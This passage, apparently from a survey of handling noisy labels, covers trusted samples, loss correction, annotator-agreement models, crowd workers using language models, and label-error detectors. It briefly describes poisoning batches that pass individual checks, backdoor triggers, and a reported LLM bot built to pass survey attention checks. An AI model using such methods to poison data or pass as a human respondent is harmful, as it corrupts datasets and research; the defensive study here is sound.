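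Some batches are harmful only in combination. Suppose the base set has 100 correctly labelled photographs of foxes, and an attacker submits fifteen batches, each containing ten mislabelled fox photographs. With any one batch added, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 100 to 10, so each batch passes if tested alone. With all fifteen added, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 150 to 100. Testing each batch together with those already accepted would probably catch the eleventh, but ten bad batches would already be in the dataset.

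Other harm appears only later. Training on an email can make a filter block a particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A backdoor has no effect until an input contains its trigger. If the trusted sample contains nothing like that message or trigger, both models will score the same. Reweighting has this weakness too, because it relies on the same sample. Both methods can also discard good data. If all the trusted photographs were taken by day, correctly labelled photographs of foxes at dusk may seem useless or even harmful.

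### Training directly on the trusted items

In the 2018 image experiments, networks trained only on trusted items did badly. They started from random weights and had to learn everything about images from a small sample. A pretrained model already has useful descriptions of its inputs, so it may need only a few labelled examples.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested this with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They used eight English datasets, on tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in sentences. The training labels came from cheap sources such as keyword rules, an approach known as weak supervision. They compared fine-tuning RoBERTa on the trusted items alone with five ways of learning from the weak labels, including Ren and colleagues' reweighting.

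None of the five methods clearly beat the rules' own labels without trusted items, which they needed at least for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. With trusted items, all five beat the rules, but training directly on the same items usually worked better still. Zhu and colleagues looked most closely at COSINE, one of the strongest methods, which partly trains a model on its own predictions. COSINE beat direct training when there were fewer than five trusted items per class. With ten per class, one form of direct training beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets. On datasets about relations between words or chemicals, direct training often needed 10 to 20 items per class to beat it. For finding names, direct training needed 50 trusted sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other, where 400 was 0.3% of the number of sentences labelled by the rules.

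This comparison favours training directly on the trusted items, because COSINE used them only to choose among versions of the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained models on the cheap labels first and then fine-tuned them on the trusted ones. After fine-tuning, ordinary training on the cheap labels matched or beat both COSINE and reweighting on every dataset, even with five trusted items per class. With 50 per class, or 500 sentences, the cheap labels improved performance by less than 1% over using the trusted items alone on six of the eight datasets.

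The choice of items for the trusted sample also matters. Fine-tuning worked best when about half of the trusted labels contradicted the noisy ones, and much worse when more than 70% agreed with them. In a dataset with 20% noise, the trusted labels for a random sample would agree with the noisy ones about 80% of the time. A random sample is right for measuring the noise rate, but adding items whose labels look doubtful may help with fine-tuning.

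### The reply, and what it counts

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older datasets were too easy. They repeated the comparison and confirmed that direct training needed fewer than 200 trusted labels to catch up on four of six older datasets. They then tried tasks with more classes, classes of very uneven size or specialised content. At each number of trusted labels, they compared direct training with the better of two alternatives: training on the cheap labels alone, or training on them and then fine-tuning on the trusted ones.

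| Task | Classes | Trusted labels at which direct training caught up | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions (Banking77) | 77 | More than 1,000 | More than 13 |
| Product reviews (Amazon31) | 31 | More than 1,000 | More than 32 |
| Chemical relations (ChemProt), original rules | 10 | About 800 | About 80 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 10 | About 1,600 | About 160 |
| Unfair contract terms (Claude9) | 9 | Not by 200, the most available | More than 22 |

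The last column shows that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A thousand labels take a lot of work to produce, but they give each class in Banking77 only 13 examples. ChemProt is better evidence for the reply, because its weak labels were still useful with dozens of trusted items per class. Better rules also doubled the crossover point there, so a poor result for weak supervision may only reflect poor rules.

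The crossover can overstate how long cheap labels stay useful, because the two curves come close together well before they meet. With the improved rules on ChemProt, training on cheap labels and then fine-tuning on 100 trusted labels gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for training directly on the trusted labels. With 803 trusted labels, accuracy was 77.8% and 77.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The crossover of 1,600 is based on F1, a different score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

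Zhang and colleagues also did not count the 250 correctly labelled examples they used to write the rules for Amazon31. Direct training did not get those examples, and the comparison would be fairer if it had. The result on Claude9 is harder to dismiss, because writing its rules took only 24 examples. Given 200 trusted labels, the average F1 over its classes was 0.58 with the labels from the rules and 0.35 without them. More than 90% of its sentences belong to one class, so a small random sample will contain hardly any examples of the others, and rules written by someone with legal training can supply them.

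### Newer methods and smaller samples

Loss correction has since become more detailed. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate separate error probabilities for each item when training reward models. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good answer gets a bad label and $\nu$ the chance of the reverse. A second network predicts both for each answer. Training adjusts this network until the labels, after correction for the predicted errors, match the trusted labels of similar answers as closely as possible. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for the label "good" and $\ell_0$ the loss for "bad", an answer labelled "good" then has the corrected loss

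$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

and an answer labelled "bad" has the same formula with the roles exchanged. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a truly good answer has a corrected loss of $(0.9\ell_1 - 0.2\ell_0)/0.7$ four times in five and $(0.8\ell_0 - 0.1\ell_1)/0.7$ otherwise. The average is exactly $\ell_1$, as if the label had always been right. The price is more variation, because the divisor shrinks as the errors become more common.

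Pan and colleagues trusted 5% of the labels in three datasets and corrupted the rest, with error probabilities that varied between answers. The scores below are again $R^2$, so higher is better, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for noise | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
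| Single-matrix loss correction (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM, an earlier method by the same group | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A trusted sample doesn't guarantee a better result. Loss correction with a single matrix did worse than a method with no trusted labels, because one matrix can't describe errors that vary from answer to answer. When Pan and colleagues replaced CleanRM's separate estimates with a single error rate, its score on HelpSteer fell to 0.100. On UltraFeedback, CleanRM's gains levelled off once it used about 60% of the trusted set, or 3% of the training data, and extra trusted labels hardly helped when only 5% of the other labels were wrong.

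The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the trusted 5% alone, so it doesn't show whether the other 95% was worth using. This is a serious gap because the networks started from an existing reward model, and direct training on trusted data has done best with strong pretrained models.

Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, found that fine-tuning a language model on 32 high-quality translations worked better than using 1,024 of medium quality. Zhu also found that inferior translations were useful when shown beside better ones to train the model to prefer the better. In a study of satellite and aerial images, *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) used a trusted 10% of the data to estimate a transition matrix. When training then excluded that 10%, the proposed method gave poor results with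 one noise-resistant loss. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the benefit seemed to come from the matrix itself.

Trusted items can also be used to correct the rules that assign the labels. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) used at most 150 trusted items this way, and the rules' labels became more accurate on eight of nine datasets. More than 150 items may need checking, because half of the sample had to be items that the rules got wrong. If the rules are right 80% of the time, finding 75 mistakes means checking about 375 items. At about $7 an item for two specialists, that costs roughly $2,600 instead of $1,050.

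Having so few trusted items also makes it hard to tell which method works best, because the owners must keep some back for testing. If they have 200 and test on 100, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than many of the differences between these methods. It therefore makes sense to try direct training first, then ordinary training on the noisy labels followed by fine-tuning, and to use a more elaborate method only if its advantage is large enough to measure.

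## Checking annotators through their agreement and error patterns

A trusted sample is expensive because it takes experts' time. A cheaper approach is to have several ordinary annotators label the same items and compare their answers. This doesn't require knowing the true labels, so it can cover far more of the dataset, but it can only reveal mistakes that the annotators don't share.

### Agreement beyond chance

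Suppose two volunteers, Ana and Ben, each decide whether 100 garden photographs show a fox:

| | Ben: fox | Ben: not a fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: fox | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Ana: not a fox | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 photographs, but they would agree on many even if neither looked at the pictures. If Ana typed "fox" at random half the time and Ben 40% of the time, both would type "fox" for 20% of the photographs and "not a fox" for 30%. Cohen's kappa takes the amount by which the actual agreement $A$ exceeds this chance agreement $C$, and divides it by the largest excess possible:

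$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6.$$

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, works the same way but calculates chance agreement from all annotators' labels pooled. With only 100 photographs, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

Kappa depends on how common each class is, so a low kappa doesn't show that the annotators are unskilled. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, on both foxes and other animals, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 82% of photographs. If half the animals are foxes, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are foxes, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, use such a case to argue that a good set of labels doesn't need a high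 kappa. Their figure is −0.053, but it assumes 90% agreement, which independent errors would not produce. The low value is still a useful warning about the rare class, since only 32% of these annotators' "fox" labels would be right.

High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. On yes-or-no questions, two people who are each right 80% of the time will agree on a wrong answer for about 4% of items if their errors are independent, and for more if they tend to make mistakes on the same items. Two people who always gave the wrong answer would have a kappa of 1. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a collection of texts in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names. Projects also tend to measure agreement on a small part of the data and then have one person label each remaining item, often without checking that the small part resembles the rest.

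### Estimating each annotator's errors

Kappa gives one number for a pair of annotators and doesn't show which of them is better. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any true answers. Their setting was medical records, in which several doctors may take a history from the same patient. Each annotator has a separate transition matrix, and the method estimates these matrices and the true labels in turn:

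1. Give each item a provisional probability for each class, usually the share of annotators who chose it. If two of three people typed "fox", the photograph counts as two thirds of a fox.
2. Estimate how common each class is, and fill in each annotator's matrix by comparing that person's labels with the provisional classes.
3. Recalculate every item's probabilities using the matrices, so that more informative annotators have more influence.
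4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

To see how the method fills in the matrices, suppose three photographs have provisional fox probabilities of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Ana labelled the first two "fox" and the third "not a fox". The probabilities add up to 2, which is the expected number of foxes. The two photographs Ana labelled "fox" contribute 1⅔ of that total, so the method estimates that she recognises 83% of foxes.

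The recalculation uses Bayes' rule. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in class $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label $y$ to an item of class $k$, then

$$P(\text{true class} = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}.$$

In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, adapted here to the garden, a fifth of the animals are foxes. Ana labels 75% of foxes and 40% of other animals "fox", Ben 65% and 30%, and a third volunteer, Cara, 90% and 20%. Ana and Ben label a photograph "fox" and Cara labels it "not a fox". Multiplying the share of each kind of animal by the probability of each volunteer's label gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for a fox and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for another animal. The probability that the photograph shows a fox is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or only 11%, although two of the three volunteers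 chose "fox".

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator. Suppose that Cara is right 90% of the time and Ana and Ben are each right 60% of the time, whatever the true class, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right (32.4%), when Cara and exactly one of the others are right (43.2%), or when only Ana and Ben are right (3.6%). These add up to 79.2%, compared with 90% for Cara alone.

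The remedy is to weight each vote by the annotator's log-odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. When the two classes are equally common, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Cara's vote then has a weight of 2.20, and Ana's and Ben's have 0.41 each, so they can't outvote her and accuracy returns to 90%. Overruling her would take six people as unreliable as Ana and Ben, all voting against her.

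It may seem surprising that anyone could discover Cara's accuracy from the labels alone. The evidence is in how often each pair agrees. If two annotators are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and their errors are independent, then

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Cara agrees with each of the others on 58% of photographs, while Ana and Ben agree on 52%. The left-hand side is 0.16 for each pair that includes Cara and 0.04 for Ana and Ben. Multiplying Cara's two values and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which equals $(2c-1)^2$, where $c$ is her accuracy. So $2c-1$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 90%.

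The calculation needs a lot of data. With 1,000 photographs, the 95% interval for Ana and Ben's agreement runs from 49% to 55%, and at 50% the calculation would divide by zero. There is also a second solution, because the square root of 0.64 could be −0.8, which would make Cara right only 10% of the time and the others 40%. Starting from the vote shares steers the method away from this solution, but that relies on the majority assumption, and Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the method fails if too many annotators are adversarial.

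They tried the method on a task with poor agreement, in which annotators chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Trained students had already labelled about 1,000 sentences for each word, and their alpha was below 0.5 on 20 of the 45 words. Workers on Mechanical Turk then supplied up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, the method assigned one sense a probability above 99% in 80% of the sentences.

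Those probabilities assume that the workers' errors are independent. If most of 25 workers misread a sentence in the same way, the method will give the wrong sense a probability close to 1.

### Test questions, timing and outlier scores

Owners can also look for careless annotators directly by mixing the ordinary items with test questions, which have known answers, perhaps from a trusted sample. Suppose annotators must get at least eight of ten yes-or-no questions right. Someone who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance. Someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing.

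With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, the 90% annotator fails only 1.5% of the time and the guesser passes about once in ten thousand attempts, but annotators spend more of their time on items whose labels the owners already know.

Test questions measure an annotator's skill only on similar items, so a test made up of clear daytime photographs won't show who has trouble labelling photographs taken at dusk. Annotators can also share the answers or let someone else take over their account. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks in which people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts in which they buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

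Attention checks, a related tool from survey research, test whether someone is reading the instructions. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the check. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* cites failure rates of 5–9% for simple checks and about 60% for demanding ones. The study excluded 616 of its 2,000 participants for failing either of two checks. Researchers can't tell how many of those failures are false alarms unless they also try the check on people they know to be attentive.

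Response times can reveal people who click without looking. *Knowledge, attitude, and correlates of HIV post-exposure prophylaxis among medical students* set a minimum of 180 seconds for a questionnaire that took the retained respondents a median of 9.1 minutes. In labelling, a fixed minimum can wrongly flag experienced annotators. Passonneau and Carpenter told their workers to expect to speed up as they became familiar with a word. A minimum time also misses anyone who works slowly but carelessly, or who pastes each item into a chatbot and waits for the answer.

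Outlier scores compare each annotator's pattern of labels with everyone else's. The obvious score, agreement with the majority, is weak. In the example above, Cara agrees with the majority vote 82% of the time, and Ana and Ben 76%, although Cara makes a quarter as many mistakes. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, use the estimated error rates instead. For two classes, their score is

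$$S = (\alpha + \beta - 1)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of foxes that the annotator labels "fox" and $\beta$ is the share of other animals that the annotator labels "not a fox". Someone who answers at random scores zero, whatever the proportions of the answers. So does someone who types "not a fox" every time, even if only 5% of the animals are foxes and this person is right 95% of the time. A perfect annotator scores 1, and so does one who always gives the opposite answer, because the owners can reverse those labels once they notice.

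Raykar and Yu simulated five good annotators and up to 100 who answered at random, all labelling the same 100 items. Their method repeatedly removes annotators who seem to be guessing and re-estimates the labels. It identified almost 90% of the random annotators, compared with about 40% for the ordinary Dawid–Skene method with a fixed cut-off.

Honest annotators can score badly too. At 60% accuracy, Ana and Ben each score 0.04, compared with 0.64 for Cara. A small sample can make a better annotator look just as poor. Someone who is right 80% of the time about both classes has a true score of 0.36. If they have seen only five foxes, there is a 6% chance that they recognised two or fewer, which would lower their estimated score to 0.04 or less, even with a perfect estimate of $\beta$. Raykar and Yu found a similar weakness when one class was rare, where a plain majority vote seemed to work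 better than either method.

### When annotators share their mistakes

All of these estimates assume that annotators make errors independently. Suppose that Ben stops looking at the photographs and copies Ana, who is right 60% of the time. Their agreement rises to 100%, while Cara still agrees with each of them on 58% of the photographs. The earlier calculation now gives Ana and Ben an accuracy of 100% and Cara 58%. Ana and Ben's kappa is 1, and both a majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method choose their label whenever Cara disagrees. The final labels are therefore right 60% of the time, although Cara is right 90% of the time.

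A shared misconception has the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show fox cubs. Ana and Ben label every cub a cat and everything else correctly, while Cara is right about 95% of the cubs and 95% of the other animals. The majority vote is then wrong about every cub. Judged by the vote, Ana and Ben make no mistakes, while Cara appears to be wrong 14% of the time, because she disagrees with it about 95 cubs and 45 other animals. Her true error rate is 5% and theirs is 10%, so an owner who dismissed the annotator with the highest apparent error rate would lose the most accurate of the three.

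Real annotators make some of the same mistakes. In CIFAR-10N, a majority vote of three workers was wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been wrong at most 8.3% of the time.

Questions with known answers can reveal when annotators' errors aren't independent. If two annotators each get about 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong, independent errors would overlap on about ten. If they overlap on 60, the annotators may be copying each other, or the same questions may be hard for both. The dataset's owners may not be able to tell which, but in either case they should give the pair less weight than two independent votes. Assigning items at random and hiding other people's answers make copying harder, but neither corrects a shared misconception.

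### Annotators who use language models

Annotators who never meet can still give matching wrong answers if they consult the same language model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites work by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after being asked not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work.

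Suppose 24% of annotators use the same model and each item goes to three annotators at random. On 14.5% of items, or about one in seven, at least two of the three will be using the model, so its output determines the vote. If a third of annotators use it, the share of such items rises to 26%.

It is hard to measure how common this is. The 2025 paper also reports evidently machine-assisted answers in up to 45% of submissions. A later version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, gives 45% as the share of people in a pilot study who tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The second claim is weaker, because people also paste text they wrote elsewhere. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks, and people may have less reason to consult a model when they only have to click a label such as "fox".

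A fully automatic respondent is a more extreme possibility. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes one built from OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each survey, the program assigned the model an invented person's age, education, income and other traits, and kept a record of its earlier answers. It also simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

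Westwood had the program take 20 standard attention checks, posing as 300 invented people for each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. He also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but beyond most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Someone who completes such a task is probably using a machine, but the program declined these tasks 97.7% of the time.

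Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the program only had to complete surveys it was given links to. It didn't have to create an account on a survey platform, build up a history there or get past checks on devices and behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that others can't check Westwood's results because he withheld his code. PNAS rejected the reply, and they published it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

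Prolific also funded a preprint that looked for such programs in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 2.4% with a sample that small. Westwood pointed out Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to the tool.

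The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, who first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, which made those tests useless for finding machines. Five others worked well, including checks on typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the verified people failed any of the five, while every commercial AI agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

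On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The figure for Prolific is not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% for verified people. If the same false-alarm rate applies online, about four in ten of the people flagged on Prolific were honest. On Mechanical Turk, where Wei and colleagues recruited the annotators for CIFAR-10N, very few of them were. (The service announced that it would take no new customers from the end of July 2026.)

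The tests caught all six agents built by outside experts who didn't know what the tests were. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and earned only $1. So fully automatic respondents seem uncommon on the better platforms for now.

This is only partly reassuring for labelling, because real people who ask a chatbot for each answer will also make matching errors. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests may miss people who use a language model to help with their own answers. The platform checks that Rothschild and colleagues describe also mainly test whether an account belongs to a real person. The best protection is to include test questions that popular models get wrong, although the owners will have to replace them as the models improve.

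A saboteur who controls several accounts can exploit voting in the same way. If three accounts vote on each item and items are assigned at random, a saboteur with 5% of the accounts would have a majority on only 0.7% of items. If annotators can choose their own items, two accounts are enough to decide the label of any item.

### Disagreement without error

Both voting and the Dawid–Skene method assume that each item has one true label, so they treat all disagreement as error. This is a poor assumption for some tasks. If 60% of annotators prefer brief answers from a chatbot and 40% prefer detailed ones, Dawid–Skene will tend to choose the brief answers and rate the other annotators as unreliable. Filtering by an outlier score might then remove those annotators, leaving a dataset with high agreement that reflects only the majority's taste.

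Categories can also be less distinct than the instructions imply. In Passonneau and Carpenter's study, the dictionary listed "fill or meet a want or need" and "satisfy a condition or restriction" as separate senses of "meet". In 19% of the sentences, the student chose the first sense and the largest share of crowd workers chose the second. The next edition of the dictionary dropped the second sense. It would be unreasonable to call the student or the crowd workers careless for disagreeing over that distinction.

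One proposal is to keep the distribution of labels and train the model to match it. If 70% of annotators label a photograph "fox" and the model gives "fox" a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. Training on the majority label alone would push $p$ towards 1 and teach the model to be certain about a picture that divides people. Keeping the distribution also helps in a test set, where contradictory labels limit the score that any model can reach.

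Three labels per item are too few to estimate how annotators' opinions are distributed. When opinion is split 70 to 30, three annotators will all choose the more popular label 34% of the time. Even 50 labels leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, has around 50 labels for each image, or about half a million in all.

Keeping every label means keeping careless and machine-written ones too. A 70-30 split looks the same whether the minority thought about their answers or clicked at random. Dataset owners can screen annotators on items with clear answers, then accept their disagreements about the rest. They can also show annotators the same item again some weeks later. Someone with a settled view will usually give the same answer, while someone guessing between two labels will change it about half the time.

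### More labels or more items

Every repeated label uses money that could have paid for a label on a new item. Suppose a project can afford 30,000 labels for a two-class task, and that errors are random and independent. It can label 30,000 items once, or 10,000 items three times and take a vote. Angluin and Laird's factor of $(1-2\eta)^2$ gives a rough idea of how many nearly noise-free items each set is worth:

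| Noise rate of one label | Noise rate after a vote of three | Worth of 30,000 single labels | Worth of 10,000 voted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 19,200 | 8,900 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 10,800 | 6,300 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 1,200 | 880 |

If items are free, labelling new ones is better than relabelling old ones at every noise rate below one half. At 20% noise, collecting three labels per item becomes better when obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. Photographs from a garden camera will usually fall below that threshold, and medical scans far above it. These figures are only a guide, especially for deep networks.

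Repeated labels are more valuable in a test set than in a training set, because test-set errors distort the measured accuracy. Estimating annotators' error rates also requires some overlap between the items they label. A team can collect several labels for part of the dataset, estimate each annotator's reliability, and then collect single labels for the rest.

The price of a label depends heavily on who provides it. Passonneau and Carpenter paid about $0.33 per sentence for up to 25 crowd labels, or little more than one cent each. The students, who mostly labelled each sentence once, cost about $0.70 per sentence. There was no sign that a student's label carried more information than a crowd worker's. These prices are from 2014 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expect online data collection to become more expensive because of the need to check that annotators are real people.

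Collecting three labels for every item is also wasteful, because a third annotator can't change the majority when the first two agree. With two classes and 20% noise, two annotators agree on 68% of items. Asking a third only about the other 32% gives the same result as a full vote, but takes an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of 3. The savings could be larger if a trained model first picked out the items whose labels look doubtful.

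## Finding wrong labels with a trained model

Comparing annotators requires several labels for the same items, and many datasets have only one label per item. Their owners can instead train a model on the suspect dataset itself, then flag the items with labels to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose 100 photographs show similar foxes, and a volunteer labelled 90 of them "fox" and ten "cat". A model trained on all 100 will at first predict "fox" for nearly every one, so the ten wrong labels stand out.

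Wrong labels no longer stand out once the model has memorised them. Some detectors avoid this problem by predicting labels only for items the model hasn't trained on. Others use predictions from throughout training, because networks usually learn wrong labels later than right ones.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced one of the best-known methods that use held-out predictions. Suppose a set of garden photographs includes 1,000 labelled "cat", and one of these shows a fox. The owners split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every photograph gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For the mislabelled fox, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.48, "fox" 0.45 and "dog" 0.07.

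The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class $j$ is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ over all the items labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of items with the observed label $j$. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for "cat", 0.75 for "dog" and only 0.40 for "fox", because foxes are rare and the model is seldom sure of them. The photograph falls short of the threshold for "cat" and exceeds the one for "fox". The method therefore counts it as a fox labelled "cat", even though "cat" is the model's top prediction. If an item exceeds several thresholds, the method picks the most probable of those classes. If it exceeds none, the method leaves it out of the count.

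These counts fill a table with a row for each observed label and a column for each apparent true class. Suppose the row for "cat" contains 600 apparent cats, 30 dogs and 120 foxes, with 250 photographs left out. The method scales the row up to total 1,000, giving 800 cats, 40 dogs and 160 foxes. The scaled table is an estimate of how many errors of each kind the dataset contains, and the owners can work out a transition matrix from it.

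The last step, pruning, removes the suspect items. Northcutt and colleagues describe several ways to choose them:

- The default is to remove the items that the method counted as errors, which are 150 of the photographs labelled "cat", including the mislabelled fox.
- Pruning by class uses the scaled total, and removes the 200 photographs with the lowest probability of "cat".
- Pruning by noise rate treats each kind of error separately. It removes the 160 photographs in which the probability of "fox" exceeds that of "cat" by most, and then 40 in the same way for "dog". The mislabelled fox has a difference of −0.03, so it might escape.

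The owners then train a new model on the remaining items, giving extra weight to classes that lost items. If a fifth of all foxes had wrong labels and were removed, each remaining fox gets a weight of 1.25.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table identifies every error exactly if the model's predictions are ideal and the correct label's probability is the highest in its row and column of the transition matrix. Ideal predictions would give every fox the probabilities in the matrix's row for foxes. This condition is demanding, because the model would already have to identify which animals were foxes. Another theorem allows for imperfect predictions. If the ideal probability of "dog" for a dog labelled "fox" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the method still counts the animal as a dog when the model's estimate is up to 0.1 too low.

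Both theorems assume that errors depend only on the true class, which isn't true of the human errors in CIFAR-10N. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, also object that training on wrong labels makes a model's probabilities less reliable, and that repeated training takes a lot of computation. The thresholds partly correct for the unreliable probabilities, because the threshold for a class rises when the model is overconfident about that class.

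The table can also reveal faults in the list of classes. In ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are contestable rather than false, and the dataset's owners would do better to redefine the classes than to change 645 labels. Northcutt and colleagues also found two classes for the same garment, the maillot.

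### Averaging predictions over training

Confident learning uses one set of predictions per item. An alternative is to train a single model on everything and record its predictions for each item at every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. Pickler and colleagues propose a score that averages these predictions. Suppose training lasts four epochs and the mislabelled fox gets these probabilities:

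| Epoch | Cat (observed label) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.105 | 0.495 |

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest average for any other class and the average for the observed label $\tilde y$:

$$S = \ln\frac{\max_{k \ne \tilde y} \bar p_k}{\bar p_{\tilde y}}.$$

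The score here is ln(0.495/0.40), or 0.21. A positive score means that, on average, the model favoured another class. Averaging preserves the evidence from the earlier epochs. By the last epoch the model has memorised the label "cat", so the same calculation on that epoch alone would give −2.4, which suggests the label is correct.

Many other detectors use the loss, which depends only on the probability of the observed label. The margin also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose two photographs are labelled "cat" and a model gives that class a probability of 0.3 for both. For the first, the rest is split evenly between "dog" and "fox", and for the second, it all goes to "fox". The losses are equal, but the logit for "cat" is 0.15 below the highest other logit for the first photograph and 0.85 below it for the second. The even split suggests that the first photograph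 is blurred, while the high probability of "fox" suggests that the second shows a fox and is mislabelled.

This distinction matters when errors turn one class into one particular other class. On CIFAR-100 with 20% pair-flip noise, Pickler and colleagues flagged as many images as there were errors. The averaged loss missed 41% of the wrong labels and the averaged margin missed 18%.

### How many errors the detectors miss

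Pickler and colleagues tested 25 detectors in 17 settings, which covered images and tables of measurements. In each setting, a detector ranked the training items by how doubtful their labels seemed, and the benchmark flagged as many items from the top of the list as there were wrong labels. A perfect detector would find every error. At a 20% noise rate, a random ranking would miss 80% of the errors, because only a fifth of the items would be flagged.

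The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that three of the detectors missed. "Held-out disagreement" flags an item whenever the held-out prediction differs from the label. The confident learning figures are for pruning by noise rate.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Random ranking | Averaged margin | Held-out disagreement | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20% | 80% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
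| CIFAR-10, pair-flip noise | 20% | 80% | 6.1% | 33.1% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.01% | 91% | 23.4% | 29.5% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.21% | 60% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 20.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38.26% | 62% | 28.4% | 33.1% | 38.3% |
| Food-101N | 18.51% | 81% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 60.1% |

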